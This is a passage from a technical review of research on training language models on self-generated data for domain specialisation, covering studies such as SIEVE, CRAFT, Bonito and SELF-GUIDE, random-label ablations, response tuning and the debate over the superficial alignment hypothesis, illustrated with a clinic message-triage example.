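The biomedical student, unlike the finance student, was trained using real documents. Its score of 36.63 apparently comes from two rounds of generation and training in which the teacher's prompt included abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. One round gave 34.57 with the abstracts and 33.72 without them. This small difference supports the researchers' view that the model already had most of the relevant knowledge.

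It is less clear how much of the gain is specific to the domain. Kang and colleagues argue that general instruction tuning does little for specialised fields, because two versions of LLaMA-65B tuned this way scored only 1.2 and 2.5 points higher than the original on the biomedical datasets. But general tuning helped their own base model, MPT-30B, much more. With five examples in the prompt, the base model averaged 30.2, a version tuned on general instructions 39.6, and the biomedical student 48.4. General instructions therefore produced about half of the student's gain (a little over a third without BioASQ-Yesno and Medical Drugs). The rest could come from broad biomedical training or from practice on the tested tasks.

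The student models may have practised the tested tasks during training, because the seeds in both domains included examples from the training sets of the test datasets. Each biomedical dataset supplied about five seeds, and most of the financial ones supplied eight. The tests therefore used new inputs for tasks that the seeds already covered.

Some of the generated examples were also nonsense. In one, the task was to decide whether a premise about the sea's acidity supported a hypothesis, but the answer was about a vitamin that didn't work for malaria. In a preliminary study, the researchers removed poor examples by hand and saw no noticeable improvement. As with Self-Instruct, the student model seems to have gained a good deal from data that were often wrong.

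### Written rules and three example queries

*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) used only three examples but also gave the model a body of written rules. In its retail task, a model calculates the price of a shopping basket under 30 discount rules. One rule gives senior citizens 15% off if they spend at least $50. The test prompt describes the customer and the basket but leaves out the rules, so a student model can succeed only if it has learned them. The three examples are queries of this kind, without answers.

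The method first splits the rules into individual items. For variety, a base model picks a few that could apply together. An instruction-tuned model then writes a query that those rules would apply to, using the three examples as a pattern. It checks every rule against the query, keeps the relevant ones, and answers the query with only those rules in its prompt. The student starts as a copy of the instruction-tuned model and trains on the answers by context distillation.

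The rules therefore supply the content, and Asawa and colleagues note that the three examples mainly show the format. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on the retail task.

| Queries in training | Rules in the teacher's prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The three examples | All 30 | 3 |
| 8,000 generated queries | All 30 | 30 |
| 8,000 generated queries | Only those the query needs | 36 |

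The teacher had access to the rules in every case, so the rise from 3% to 30% came from the generated queries. Thousands of baskets can involve all the rules in many combinations, rather than the few rules that three baskets can involve. This is good evidence that inputs a model generates itself can be useful for training, provided that something else supplies the information needed to answer them.

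Leaving irrelevant rules out of the teacher's prompt probably helped by improving its answers. To test how much the queries mattered, the researchers replaced the generated ones with 4,096 "oracle" queries from the program that had produced the test. A student trained on these queries, with all 30 rules in the teacher's prompt, scored 27.1%. A student trained on 4,096 generated queries, each paired only with the rules it needed, scored 34.0%. Good answers therefore seem to have mattered more than realistic queries, but the test had only 256 questions, so the difference is about 18 questions.

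The student without the rules also did 37.7% better than the original model with all 30 rules in its prompt. The teacher's task was easier because its prompt contained only the relevant rules, so this comparison doesn't show that the student outperformed its teacher. Sorting the rules in advance used extra computation, and training stored the results.

A developer with a fixed budget can generate many queries with one answer each, or fewer queries with several answers each. With about 4,000 answers, one answer per query gave 34.0%, compared with 30.2% for 512 queries with eight answers each. With about 8,000 answers, 1,024 queries with eight answers each gave 38.0%, compared with 35.8% for 8,192 queries with one answer each. Asawa and colleagues suggest that repeated answers become useful once the queries are varied enough. This is plausible, but the second difference is only about six test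 questions.

The method failed with Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 4.5% with the rules in its prompt and 3.4% after training without them. The model could hardly use the rules in its prompt, so its answers contained little worth learning. Rnj-1, another model of the same size, scored 14.0% with the rules in its prompt and 17.0% after training. These results fit the theory that a student's gain depends on how much the prompt improves its teacher's answers.

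The students did learn some longer material. One test was translating from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, using a grammar book and parallel examples of about 50,000 tokens. The score, which measures overlap in short sequences of letters, rose from 15.9 without the book to 24.5 after training, but was still below that of the original model with the book in its prompt.

All of these tests use new inputs for the same task, so they don't show whether a student model that has learned the discounts could, for example, explain one to a customer. The lesson about the source of the content is more useful for the clinic. If the receptionist wrote down the danger rule, that one sentence would clarify what the three labelled messages leave unclear.

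### Real text from the domain

In *CRAFT Your Dataset*, Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) started from 8 or 32 handwritten examples of a task and searched 383 million web documents for similar text. Mistral 7B Instruct then turned each document they found into a new example, with three of the handwritten examples in its prompt. The researchers trained the base version of Mistral 7B on up to 25,000 of these new examples.

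A student trained on the 32 seeds alone is a useful comparison because it had already had a chance to learn the format. With 25,000 generated examples, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 80.4% in biology, 48.0% in medicine and 62.1% on common-sense questions, compared with 65.7%, 39.1% and 55.3% for the seeds alone. The scoring used the probabilities that the model gave to the permitted answers, so rambling replies can't explain the difference.

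The quality of the seeds made little difference. The researchers compared their own handwritten seeds with seeds from the target datasets and with seeds that Mistral had written without any examples. Accuracy varied by at most about one point on the medical and common-sense questions. On summaries, the handwritten seeds initially led by nine points, but the gap shrank as the dataset grew. If seeds written by the model work about as well as real ones, the real ones can't be giving the model much information about the task that it didn't already have. Using 32 seeds instead of 8 raised accuracy in biology from 74.3% to 79.9%, but changed results on the other tasks by no more than about a point.

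The choice of seeds affected scores more without the documents. Across the three sources of seeds, the scores of students trained on 25,000 examples had an average standard deviation of 1.57 points with *CRAFT* and 4.31 points with Self-Instruct. Self-Instruct also usually gave lower scores at that size, and its biology questions contained factual errors. One gave the absence of a cell wall as a characteristic feature of prokaryotic cells, which include bacteria. A developer who relies on purely self-generated data should therefore choose seeds more carefully than the results with documents suggest.

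Performance on the cooking recipe task fell as the dataset grew from 32 to 25,000 examples. As the researchers generated more recipes, the search returned less relevant documents, and some recipes were vague or combined several dishes, such as one that began with salad greens and ended with a scoop of ice cream.

Jiang, Drummond and Cohn (2025), in *Few-Shot Multilingual Open-Domain QA from Five Examples*, also found that the seed examples didn't have to come from the target domain. For each of several languages, they put five question-and-answer examples in a prompt and had a model write more from Wikipedia passages in that language. Examples in other languages worked almost as well as examples in the target language. This would be expected if the passages supply the content and the seed examples mainly show the style of question.

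The best test of whether a student model learns the domain or the task uses no seed examples. In *Learning to Generate Instruction Tuning Datasets for Zero-Shot Task Adaptation*, Nayak, Nan and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Bonito to turn a passage of text into an instruction and an answer. The developer tells Bonito which type of task to write, such as yes-or-no questions. The researchers used it on unlabelled text from seven datasets, including medical abstracts and contracts, and trained other models on the instructions and answers it produced. This raised Mistral-7B's average F1 score from 27.6 to 66.7, while further training on the unlabelled text alone raised it only to 32.0.

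Learning the answer format probably explains some of this gain, but not all of it. For yes-or-no questions and for judging whether a text supports a statement, the researchers compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, so the model couldn't lose points by writing something else. Mistral's score on statements about contracts still rose from 31.2 to 71.9. Some of that rise could come from Mistral no longer favouring one label, but a gain of about 40 points suggests it also got better at the task.

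The researchers then tested whether the improvement came from the domain. After training on existing examples of the right type of task, without the text of the seven datasets, Mistral-7B averaged 67.5, slightly higher than the 66.7 from Bonito's domain data. Further training on domain data raised the average to 68.4, or to 70.0 when the data was generated by a version of Bonito specialised in the type of task. For a version of Mistral that already had instruction tuning, the corresponding gains were zero and half a point. Most of the original 39-point rise therefore came from learning the type of task, which the model could do without the domain's text.

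Domain data raised the score on questions about medical abstracts from 36.7 to as much as 49.3, an exception to the average result. Nayak and colleagues attribute this gain to the large number of training examples for that dataset. Some other scores had little room to rise because the existing examples included a dataset very similar to three of the tests.

In the Bonito study, ordinary instruction-tuned models were poor replacements for Bonito. Training on tasks written by Mistral-7B-Instruct improved the base version of Mistral on average, but substantially lowered the scores of an instruction-tuned version. This is consistent with the gains coming from learning the format, since the base model had to learn how to respond to a request and the tuned model already could. A clinic that starts from an instruction-tuned model may therefore gain less from self-generated data, and may even make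 the model worse.

### Other ways to specify a domain

Some domains are hard to describe and have no handy collection of documents. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specific Data Synthesis for LLMs via Minimal Sufficient Representation Learning*, tried to extract what tens or hundreds of examples have in common. Their method, Domino, learns a set of vectors $D$ that takes the place of a written prompt. Alongside it, each example $X_i$ has vectors $S_i$ of its own. Training minimises

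$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(X_i \mid D)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(X_i \mid D, S_i)}{\sum_{j\neq i}p(X_j \mid D, S_i)}$$

The first part makes $D$ useful for producing all of the examples. The second part is small when $S_i$ helps to produce only its own example, so details specific to that example end up in $S_i$. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. The model then generates new data from $D$ alone. In the clinic's case, $D$ should capture that a patient's message comes before a one-word label, and each $S_i$ should capture the details of one message, such as a tight chest or a Tuesday appointment.

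On programming tests, training on Domino's data raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by up to 4.63% relative to instruction-tuned models. Plain fine-tuning on the original examples sometimes failed to improve results or even made them worse. Domino separates what the examples share from what they don't, but a shared feature may be superficial rather than part of the domain. If all of the seed examples happen to be short, shortness will end up in $D$. The researchers' comparison of real and generated programming problems mainly shows that they share a layout, with a description, examples and constraints.

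*DS²-Instruct* (Xu, Samia and Liu, 2026) used a description of the task instead of seeds. A model lists keywords for the domain, expands the list with basic and advanced concepts, and adds terms from public documents. It then writes questions about the keywords at six levels of difficulty, from recalling a fact to creating something new, and discards any it answers inconsistently. Students trained on this data did substantially better than those trained with earlier methods, including a version of Self-Instruct with handwritten seeds from the domain. The researchers made a separate dataset for each of seven tests, so each student practised the type of question on which it was tested.

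Training on too narrow a type of question can affect how a model solves harder ones. *Synthetic Function Demonstrations Improve Generation in Low-Resource Programming Languages* (McKenna, Xu et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to write 6,440 examples of spreadsheet formulas, each demonstrating one function. After training on them, a small model answered 28.6% of questions about tables correctly, up from 15.3%. It had learned useful facts about functions, but it had also copied the simple structure of its examples. In a sample of its answers, 64.3% of the formulas used only one function, compared with 44.4% before training. Errors in planning a solution rose from 25 to 33 in a sample of 100, while errors in reading the table fell from 35 to 13.

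### Tasks left out of training

Even on the same task, a model can do worse on inputs from another source. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026) tested models that decide whether evidence supports a medical claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. Models trained on the SciFact dataset scored between 86% and 88% on it, but only between 36% and 44% on another dataset, HealthVer. In SciFact, claims with insufficient evidence came with no evidence text, so the models could identify them by checking whether any text was there. A model trained on 1,008 examples from HealthVer scored 69.3% on SciFact.

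The data in that study weren't self-generated, but a model's own data could easily contain a similar shortcut. If most of the clinic's generated urgent messages contained "since this morning", a student could learn to rely on that phrase. A test on more generated messages wouldn't reveal the problem.

Ziegler and colleagues compared their own student with one trained on 1,192 human-written biology questions. On further questions from the same human-written collection, the student trained on it scored 92.7% and theirs scored 80.4%. On four sets of biology and medical questions from MMLU, the two were almost level, at 65.8% and 66.5% respectively. The first student's advantage was evidently tied to one collection of questions. However, the task was still answering multiple-choice questions about biology.

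The table shows what was new for the student in the main test of each study.

| Study | Source of content besides the model | New at the test |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 80 or 90 seeds, and medical abstracts for biomedicine | Inputs for tasks among the seeds |
| Asawa and colleagues | Written rules and three queries | Inputs for the same task |
| Nayak and colleagues | Unlabelled text and the type of task | Inputs for a known type of task, with five wordings of the instruction |
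| Ziegler and colleagues | 8 or 32 seeds and web documents | Inputs for the same task, some from other collections |
| Jiang and colleagues | Five seeds per language and Wikipedia | Questions of the same kind, some in new languages |
| Ye, Yu and colleagues | Tens to hundreds of examples | Problems of the kind in the examples |
| Xu, Samia and Liu | A task description and public documents | Inputs for the described task |
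| McKenna and colleagues | Documentation and real tables | Questions, some of which need several functions |

None of these tests holds out a whole task within the domain from training, so they don't show that a student can follow new instructions there. For the clinic, the seeds could cover sorting messages and scheduling appointments, and the test could cover drafting replies.

Removing a task from the seeds doesn't guarantee that the student won't practise it, because the model may generate it anyway. *Self-Specialization* prompted its model for varied tasks, including classification, editing and open-ended writing. Some of the clinic's generated tasks might therefore involve drafting a reply to a patient, even if no seed did. A good score on replies would then show that the generated data covered more than the seeds, but it wouldn't show transfer to a task the student hadn't practised.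 A developer can distinguish broader coverage from transfer by training one student on all of the generated data and another on the same data without any drafting tasks.

A gain on a left-out task could still come from a general readiness to follow instructions. To measure the part that belongs to the domain, a developer can compare it with the gain on a similar task elsewhere. Write $s$ for the student's score and $b$ for the original model's. The domain's share of the gain is then

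$$(s_{\text{inside}} - b_{\text{inside}}) - (s_{\text{outside}} - b_{\text{outside}})$$

If the clinic's student model improved by 12 points at drafting replies to patients and by 10 points at drafting replies to a bank's customers, only two points of the first gain would be specific to the clinic's domain. This assumes that the two tasks are about equally hard to improve on, and a developer can only roughly match their difficulty.

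Specialisation can also lower a model's scores outside its domain. In *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026), specialising Qwen3-1.7B with the paper's own method raised accuracy from 34.2% to 59.5% on financial questions, from 63.2% to 74.2% on medical ones and from 69.4% to 80.1% on legal ones. The average on three general tests fell by 2.6, 1.4 and 0.9 points respectively. Ordinary fine-tuning gave slightly higher scores in each domain but lowered the general average by 5.8 to 7.4 points. The general tests measure knowledge and common sense through multiple-choice questions, so they can't show whether specialisation changed the model's ability to follow unfamiliar instructions.

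## Ablations that separate answer format from the task

In the single-domain studies, a student could raise its score a lot just by answering in the right form, as Self-Specialization's student did on yes-or-no questions. An ablation can measure this effect directly by training on answers that have the right form but no connection to the questions. Zhao and colleagues ran this ablation on SELF-GUIDE, their method for adapting a model to one task from up to three examples. On classification tasks, training with random labels still produced about three fifths of the gain. Most of the other two fifths came from one task, on which the model had done better before any training.

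### SELF-GUIDE from generation to test

The clinic example follows SELF-GUIDE's two passes, which generate inputs first and then labels. SELF-GUIDE used Vicuna-7B-1.5, a model instruction-tuned on people's conversations with chatbots. When the model writes an input, its prompt includes the seeds and some of its earlier inputs, which are marked as less reliable. Each input is written to fit a random label, but that label doesn't go into the training data because the model labels every input again in the second pass. The inputs are sampled at a higher temperature (more randomness) to make them varied, and the labels at a lower one to make them more dependable.

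Besides the length filter, SELF-GUIDE has another filter that removes greetings, stray characters and, in classification, any answer that isn't a permitted label. The model then trains on the few hundred remaining examples.

Zhao and colleagues took 22 tasks from the Super-NaturalInstructions benchmark. They used half of them to choose settings such as the temperatures, picking the settings with the best worst-case result relative to prompting. They tested on the other half, which consisted of seven classification tasks and four text-generation tasks. The settings therefore depend slightly on human-labelled data, but not on any from the tested tasks.

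The three examples stay in the prompt during training and testing, so all the scores are few-shot. This is puzzling because the zero-update calculation predicts no systematic change when the teacher and student have the same prompt.

The filter for permitted labels explains much of it. Let $L$ be the set of permitted labels and $p$ the original model. If the filter deletes every other answer, a student that matches the remaining data will answer with probabilities

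$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{\ell \in L} p(\ell \mid x)}$$

Suppose the clinic's model, given the message about the sore knee, has a 60% chance of writing one particular chatty reply, a 28% chance of writing "appointment" and a 12% chance of writing "urgent". Under greedy decoding it writes the chatty reply and scores zero. After filtering and training, the chances are 70% for "appointment" and 30% for "urgent", so it writes "appointment". If that is correct, the score on this message rises from 0 to 100, although the ratio between the chances of the two labels is still 7 to 3.

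### Training on random labels

For the ablation, Zhao and colleagues kept the generated inputs but replaced every label with a random one, then trained and tested the model as before. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct label. The last column shows the original model's accuracy on only the answers that contained a label, calculated from the reported share of answers without one.

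| Task | Original model, prompted | Trained on random labels | Trained on its own labels | Original model, when it gave a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (IMPPRES) | 17.6 | 33.2 | 35.2 | about 50 |
| Entailment (SciTail) | 8.5 | 49.9 | 54.5 | about 85 |
| SICK, task 1612 | 51.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 51 |
| SICK, task 1615 | 0.5 | 33.3 | 33.1 | about 25 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.0 | 50.0 | 82.2 | about 97 |
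| What a pronoun refers to | 29.1 | 44.5 | 44.7 | about 39 |
| Parts of speech | 35.1 | 50.0 | 50.7 | about 49 |
| Average | 33.2 | 42.0 | 47.7 | |

Training on the model's own labels raised the average by 14.5 points, and training on random labels raised it by 8.8, so 8.8 points of the gain required no correct labels. The film reviews account for about 4.6 of the remaining 5.7 points. On the other six tasks, the model's own labels beat random ones by an average of only 1.2 points.

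Zhao and colleagues agree that random labels can teach a model the answer format, but they read the further improvement from its own labels more favourably, as evidence of "a deeper comprehension of the task itself". That is hard to accept for the film reviews, because the prompted model scored 90.0 before training and 82.2 after training on its own labels. Random labels taught the other student that the label has nothing to do with the review, and its accuracy fell to 50.0. The 32-point difference between the two students therefore mostly measures how much ability the random labels destroyed, while the model's own labels preserved most of an ability it already had.

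### Comparison with chance

The students trained on random labels did about as well as guessing, which would score 50% with two equally common labels and 33.3% with three. IMPPRES has three labels in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. The pronoun task also has three possible answers (either of two names, or neither), according to Hugging Face's *task329 gap classification*. On the other five tasks, the random-label scores are within 0.1 points of 50.0 or 33.3, which suggests two or three equally common labels. The pronoun score of 44.5 is above 33.3, but a student could get it by always choosing the same answer, if that answer is correct 44.5% of the time.

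The original model scored below these guessing levels on five of the seven tasks, despite having read the instruction and three examples, because an average of 45% of its answers contained no label. On one of the SICK tasks, the share was 98%. After training, every answer on every task contained a label. The original model did better than guessing only on the film reviews and the other SICK task, and training on its own labels lowered its score on both.

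On both SICK tasks, the student seems to have given nearly every input the same label. Zhao and colleagues report the L1 distance between the student's answers and the correct ones, which adds up, over all the labels, how far the share of each label in the answers is from its true share. A student that always gives one of three equally common labels has a distance of

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.33$$

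The reported distance is 1.33 on both tasks. On parts of speech it is only 0.16, so the student used its labels in nearly the right proportions, but its accuracy of 50.7% was hardly better than chance. The researchers treat a smaller distance as a sign of high-quality data. Most of the improvement, however, comes from eliminating answers without a label.

Among answers that contained a label, the original model's were more accurate than the student's on four of the seven tasks. This comparison overstates the original model's relative accuracy if it gave labels mainly for easy inputs. That is possible for SciTail, where it labelled only about a tenth of the inputs, but it isn't a problem for the film reviews, where it labelled 93%. A fairer test would compare the probabilities that each model assigns to the permitted labels, as Nayak and colleagues did for yes-or-no questions, so that neither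 model would lose points for rambling.

Several smaller experiments by Zhao and colleagues also point to format. On SciTail, replacing the equals sign and line break between the word "input" and each example's text in the prompt with two line breaks raised the original model's accuracy from 8.5% to 29.5%, a rise nearly half as large as the 46-point gain from training. When they put generated examples into the prompt instead of training on them, accuracy on film reviews fell from 90.0% to 10.0%. This was because the model tended to write more examples instead of answering on classification tasks, not because it had lost the ability to recognise a favourable review.

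Randomising the labels of the three examples in the prompt, without any training, lowered the original model's average score from 33.2 to 30.3. The whole fall came from the film reviews and the SICK task on which it had beaten guessing, while its scores on the other five tasks rose slightly. Correct labels seem to have mattered only where the model was already doing the task.

A student trained only on the three seeds averaged 45.0, so the hundreds of generated examples added 2.7 points. Another student, trained on about 30 generated examples on average, scored 42.0. Its results were within 0.1 points of the random-label student's on every task, even though its labels came from the model. A small set of self-labelled examples was apparently enough to teach the format but too small to preserve the student's ability to choose the right answer. For the clinic, the riskiest point to stop is therefore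 after the first few dozen generated messages.

All of these figures come from one old model with 7 billion parameters. A current model would seldom leave out the label when its prompt contained three examples, so the gain from learning the format should be much smaller. It is unclear whether the gain from learning the task would be any larger, since on this evidence it was close to zero everywhere except on SciTail and possibly IMPPRES.

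### The tasks with written answers

On the four tasks that call for written text, the average ROUGE-L score rose from 41.6 to 59.4. Two of the tasks were to paraphrase a question, one was to name what two texts have in common, and one was to correct a clumsy sentence. Zhao and colleagues ran no scrambled version of these tasks, so we can't tell from their data how much of the gain came from learning the answer format and how much from getting better at the tasks.

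Leaving out extra words may explain much of the gain, though, as it probably does in Self-Instruct. Suppose the clumsy sentence and its correction both have ten words and share nine of them in order. A model that copies the sentence unchanged scores $2 \times 9/(10+10)$, or 90 out of 100. If it first writes fifteen words of introduction that don't overlap with the correction, it scores $2 \times 9/(25+10)$, or about 51. On the correction task, the original model scored 49.2 and the student 78.5, a gain the student could have made by learning only to leave out the introduction.

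The filter ablations support this explanation, because each type of task benefited from the filter that controlled the form that affects its score. Removing the length filter lowered the average on the written tasks from 59.4 to 55.7, while classification accuracy stayed at 47.7%. Removing the filter for greetings and stray text lowered classification accuracy to 43.6% and made no real difference to the written tasks.

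A student trained on about 27 generated examples averaged 59.4, the same as one trained on the full set. Training on the three seeds alone gave 52.9, so generated data did help. On the correction task, however, the three seeds gave 86.2 and generated data gave 78.5, perhaps because many of the generated examples, unlike the seeds, contained no real corrections.

### Instruction following without instructions

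A broader version of this question is whether a model needs to see instructions in training to follow them. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained base models on the 1,030 answers in the LIMA dataset with every instruction left blank. They call this response tuning. A model can learn from such data what good answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which request.

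They then compared each response-tuned model, which was trained on answers alone, with a copy trained on the same answers paired with their instructions. A judge model picked the better of two answers, with a correction for length, so 50% would mean the two models were equally good. After response tuning, Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons and OLMo-7B won 43.7%. Without any tuning, they won 2.4% and 4.7%. Training on answers alone therefore produced most of the improvement in these comparisons.

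Hewitt and colleagues checked two ways the training text could have contained instructions. About a tenth of the answers began by restating the request, so they had GPT-4 rewrite those answers, and OLMo still won 43.3% of its comparisons. The training text also labeled the speakers "user" and "assistant". Replacing these labels with A and B lowered Llama's result only slightly, to 41.8%. It is harder to rule out instructions in the original pretraining data. OLMo's developers hadn't deliberately included any, but web text contains many questions followed by answers, and both models may have learned from these how requests and answers are connected.

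If a base model can already connect requests and answers, it is odd that it doesn't answer. The researchers' explanation is that it prefers a good answer to a misplaced one, but prefers some other kind of text, such as a further question, to both. Their response-ranking test checks the first half of this. It takes two requests with their answers and asks whether the model satisfies

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request}) > p(\text{other answer} \mid \text{request})$$

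A model that ignored the request would pass half the time. Llama-2-7B passed 80.4% of the time before any tuning and 77.4% after instruction tuning, and OLMo passed 74.5% before and 74.3% after. Instruction tuning did not improve the ranking, so raising the probability of answers in general should be enough for the model to produce the right ones.

The ranking test is easy, however, because the other answer belongs to an unrelated request. After a request for a tiramisu recipe, even a model that couldn't tell a good recipe from a bad one would assign a higher probability to text about mascarpone than to text about tax law. Passing this test doesn't ensure that the clinic's model can choose between "urgent" and "appointment" for the same message, since each is the right answer to some messages.

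Response tuning also suggests a less damaging ablation than random labels. The clinic could train one student on labels without any messages and measure how much of the gain remains. Random labels attached to real messages train the student to ignore the messages, whereas answers with a blank in place of the instruction don't. That may be why Llama kept its ability to match answers to requests while Vicuna lost its ability to judge film reviews.

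### Poems, chess and three rules

Hewitt and colleagues next tested whether the answers had to be of the right kind. They trained the same base models on one narrow task at a time, then gave them the same general requests. The table shows how often, in percent, each model beat the instruction-tuned copy.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
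| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems from their titles | 571 | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes from their names | 1,000 | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games from the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

A model trained only to write poems answered in ordinary prose when asked how the American states got their names. This is transfer to other domains, the most demanding of the four levels, since the training data covered only poetry. It supports the elicitation account's prediction that training can bring out a general readiness to answer.

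It also shows that such a gain is weak evidence that the model learned the training task. If training on poems can improve answers about kickball, then a student model trained on labelled clinic messages may get better at drafting replies to patients without having learned any medicine from those messages. The comparison with a similar task outside the domain is therefore essential, especially when the student is a base model.

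Some surface features did carry over. The model trained on mathematics ended many unrelated answers with four hash signs and a whole number, as its training answers did. It used the full style of those answers mainly when a request resembled a mathematics problem. A model trained on recipes began its list of state names with a hyphen, like a recipe's ingredient list. The chess model was the exception and answered almost everything with a chess game. The researchers suspect this is because games begin in so few ways. The clinic's three one-word labels are even less varied than chess openings, so its student may behave more like the chess model than the poetry model.

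To find out how simple the necessary change is, Hewitt and colleagues wrote one by hand. They left Llama's weights alone and multiplied its probability for each possible next word $w$, given the text $x$ so far, by a factor that depends on a score $r$:

$$p_{\text{new}}(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w,x)}$$

Three rules set the score. The first makes the answer increasingly likely to end as it gets longer. The second penalises words that have already appeared. The third changes the scores of 15 fixed items. These include "I" and "should", which base models often use in needless refusals, and the symbols for lists and headings. "I" has a score of −5, which divides its odds relative to an unaffected word by about 148.

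With these rules, Llama won 24.4% of comparisons, slightly more than after training on poems or mathematics. Removing the rule about endings lowered this to 10.4%, removing the penalty for repetition to 14.3%, and removing the changes to fixed items to 16.3%. The rules contain no information about any task, so everything useful in the answers came from pretraining. This is the cleanest evidence for elicitation in these experiments, and it fits the suspicion that Self-Instruct's benchmark gain came largely from learning to stop.

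The win rates are weak evidence that the answers were good. The comparison model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about a thousand examples. Of the three rule-based answers the researchers print, they consider only one, about kickball, really good. An answer from one of the single-task models wrongly traced Kentucky's name to a "Col. James Kent". When both answers are weak, a judge may prefer the one that looks more like an answer.

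### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These results are part of a debate that began in 2023, when LIMA claimed that tuning teaches a model little more than which format to use. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al., 2024) added support by getting base models to follow instructions with a carefully written prompt and a few examples, without changing any weights. It also examined tuned models' answers word by word and found, according to Hewitt and colleagues, that the base model would have chosen the same word 77.7% of the time.

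The figure is less decisive than it sounds. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, while the other 5% decide the game. Working out which moves to change, and how, could require most of the strong program's ability. Their three rules show that a few fixed adjustments were enough to produce the general form of an answer, but the objection still applies to choosing the word that makes an answer correct.

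Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), after training open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged these models competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed little or no progress towards ChatGPT's ability on tasks that the training answers didn't cover well. The models learned ChatGPT's confident style much more readily than its accuracy. Alpaca's mistake about Tanzania's capital shows the same pattern.

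Like Alpaca, these models learned from a stronger teacher, so the study applies only indirectly to self-generated data. The clinic's student model doesn't get new facts from a stronger teacher, but it also isn't trained to imitate confidence that its own knowledge doesn't support.

### Evidence that tuning adds ability

To test the format claim, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* trained Llama-3-8B on 100, 1,000 or all 7,500 of GSM8K's arithmetic training problems and used GPT-4o to classify every wrong answer by type of error. Most format errors were gone after 100 examples, as LIMA would predict, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the number of examples grew. Accuracy on several tasks followed a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $P$ is accuracy and $D$ is the number of examples. With $b = 4$, for instance, doubling accuracy would take 16 times as much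 data.

They also trained one copy of the model on about 1,000 general examples from LIMA and another on 1,000 arithmetic problems. On new problems, the LIMA model was right 14.7% of the time and the arithmetic model 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged which answers were better, the LIMA model won 84.4% of comparisons and the arithmetic model 0.24%. The judge favored conversational style over correct answers. This makes it hard to infer ability from win rates, including those for poems and hand-written rules.

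The 32-point difference in accuracy is good evidence that training on a task can teach a model more than a chat format, which contradicts the broad claim that tuning is always superficial. But the arithmetic model trained on correct solutions written by people, and self-generated data has no such outside source. The result therefore doesn't show whether self-generated data can also add ability.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured how much of a tuned model's improvement a shallow change could reproduce. In a language model, many layers turn a text into a vector, and a last layer turns that vector into a score for each possible next word. They froze all but the last layer of the base versions of Llama 2, then trained that layer to imitate the tuned chat versions. This training could change which words the model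 preferred, but not how the model processed the question.

| Model | Arithmetic problems solved (%) | Truthful and informative answers (%) | Unsafe answers to harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7 | 34 | 66 |
| 7B base, new last layer | 14.0 | 66 | 0 |
| 7B chat | 23.0 | 68 | 0 |
| 13B base | 6.6 | 23 | 80 |
| 13B base, new last layer | 22.6 | 55 | 0 |
| 13B chat | 32.4 | 71 | 0 |

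The last layer alone reproduced the whole improvement in safety and more than half of the improvement in arithmetic. Part of the arithmetic gain came from style, since the adjusted model began with phrases like "To find the total cost" and then worked in steps. Format can therefore improve accuracy by leading a model to reason in steps, so gains in format and ability aren't always separate. In one problem, though, the adjusted model correctly calculated the three costs of a pastry order as 204, 160 and 330 dollars but added them up to 894 instead of 694, the total the chat model got. The adjusted model matched the chat model most closely in the first few words of an answer.

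The clinic's labels are single words, so better formatting can't help in this way. If its student model improves at sorting, formatting can explain why it now gives a label, but not why it picks the right one.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that nothing justifies equating "superficial" with a change to the last layer. They measured adaptation by program length and found that training only that layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate. Much shorter programs did better. One of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) after compression raised Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on the arithmetic problems to 72.2%, while no base model they tested exceeded 29.6% without adaptation. The best programs at such lengths were mostly prompts.

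They also answer the objection that performance keeps improving with more data. Their version of the hypothesis only requires a short program to reach a stated score, so 545 bytes can be enough for 72.2% even if a higher score would take far more. This is a sensible change, but it gives up part of the original claim, because the best results still took much longer programs, of more than a megabyte on IFEval. Reliably following exact instructions takes a good deal more than the three rules that may be enough to make a model look as if it follows instructions.

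Some of their results support the view that training adds ability. Using prompts, small datasets and adjustments to the base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, their best scores were 58.4% on arithmetic and 49.6% on following precise instructions. After the developers' further training, the best scores were 82.8% and 70.5%. However, the further training included the training data for both tests, and better methods might have got more out of the base model.

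Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, ask whether the model could have produced an answer within a realistic budget of attempts before training. Training that makes such answers more frequent is elicitation, and training that makes new answers obtainable within that budget is creation, whether the method is imitation or reinforcement learning. The budget is needed because almost any text has some probability under a language model, so it is not very useful to ask only whether an answer was possible.

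Their mathematics explains why elicitation can look like a sudden new ability. Training that rewards good answers while keeping the model close to its starting point changes the odds between two answers $a$ and $b$ to

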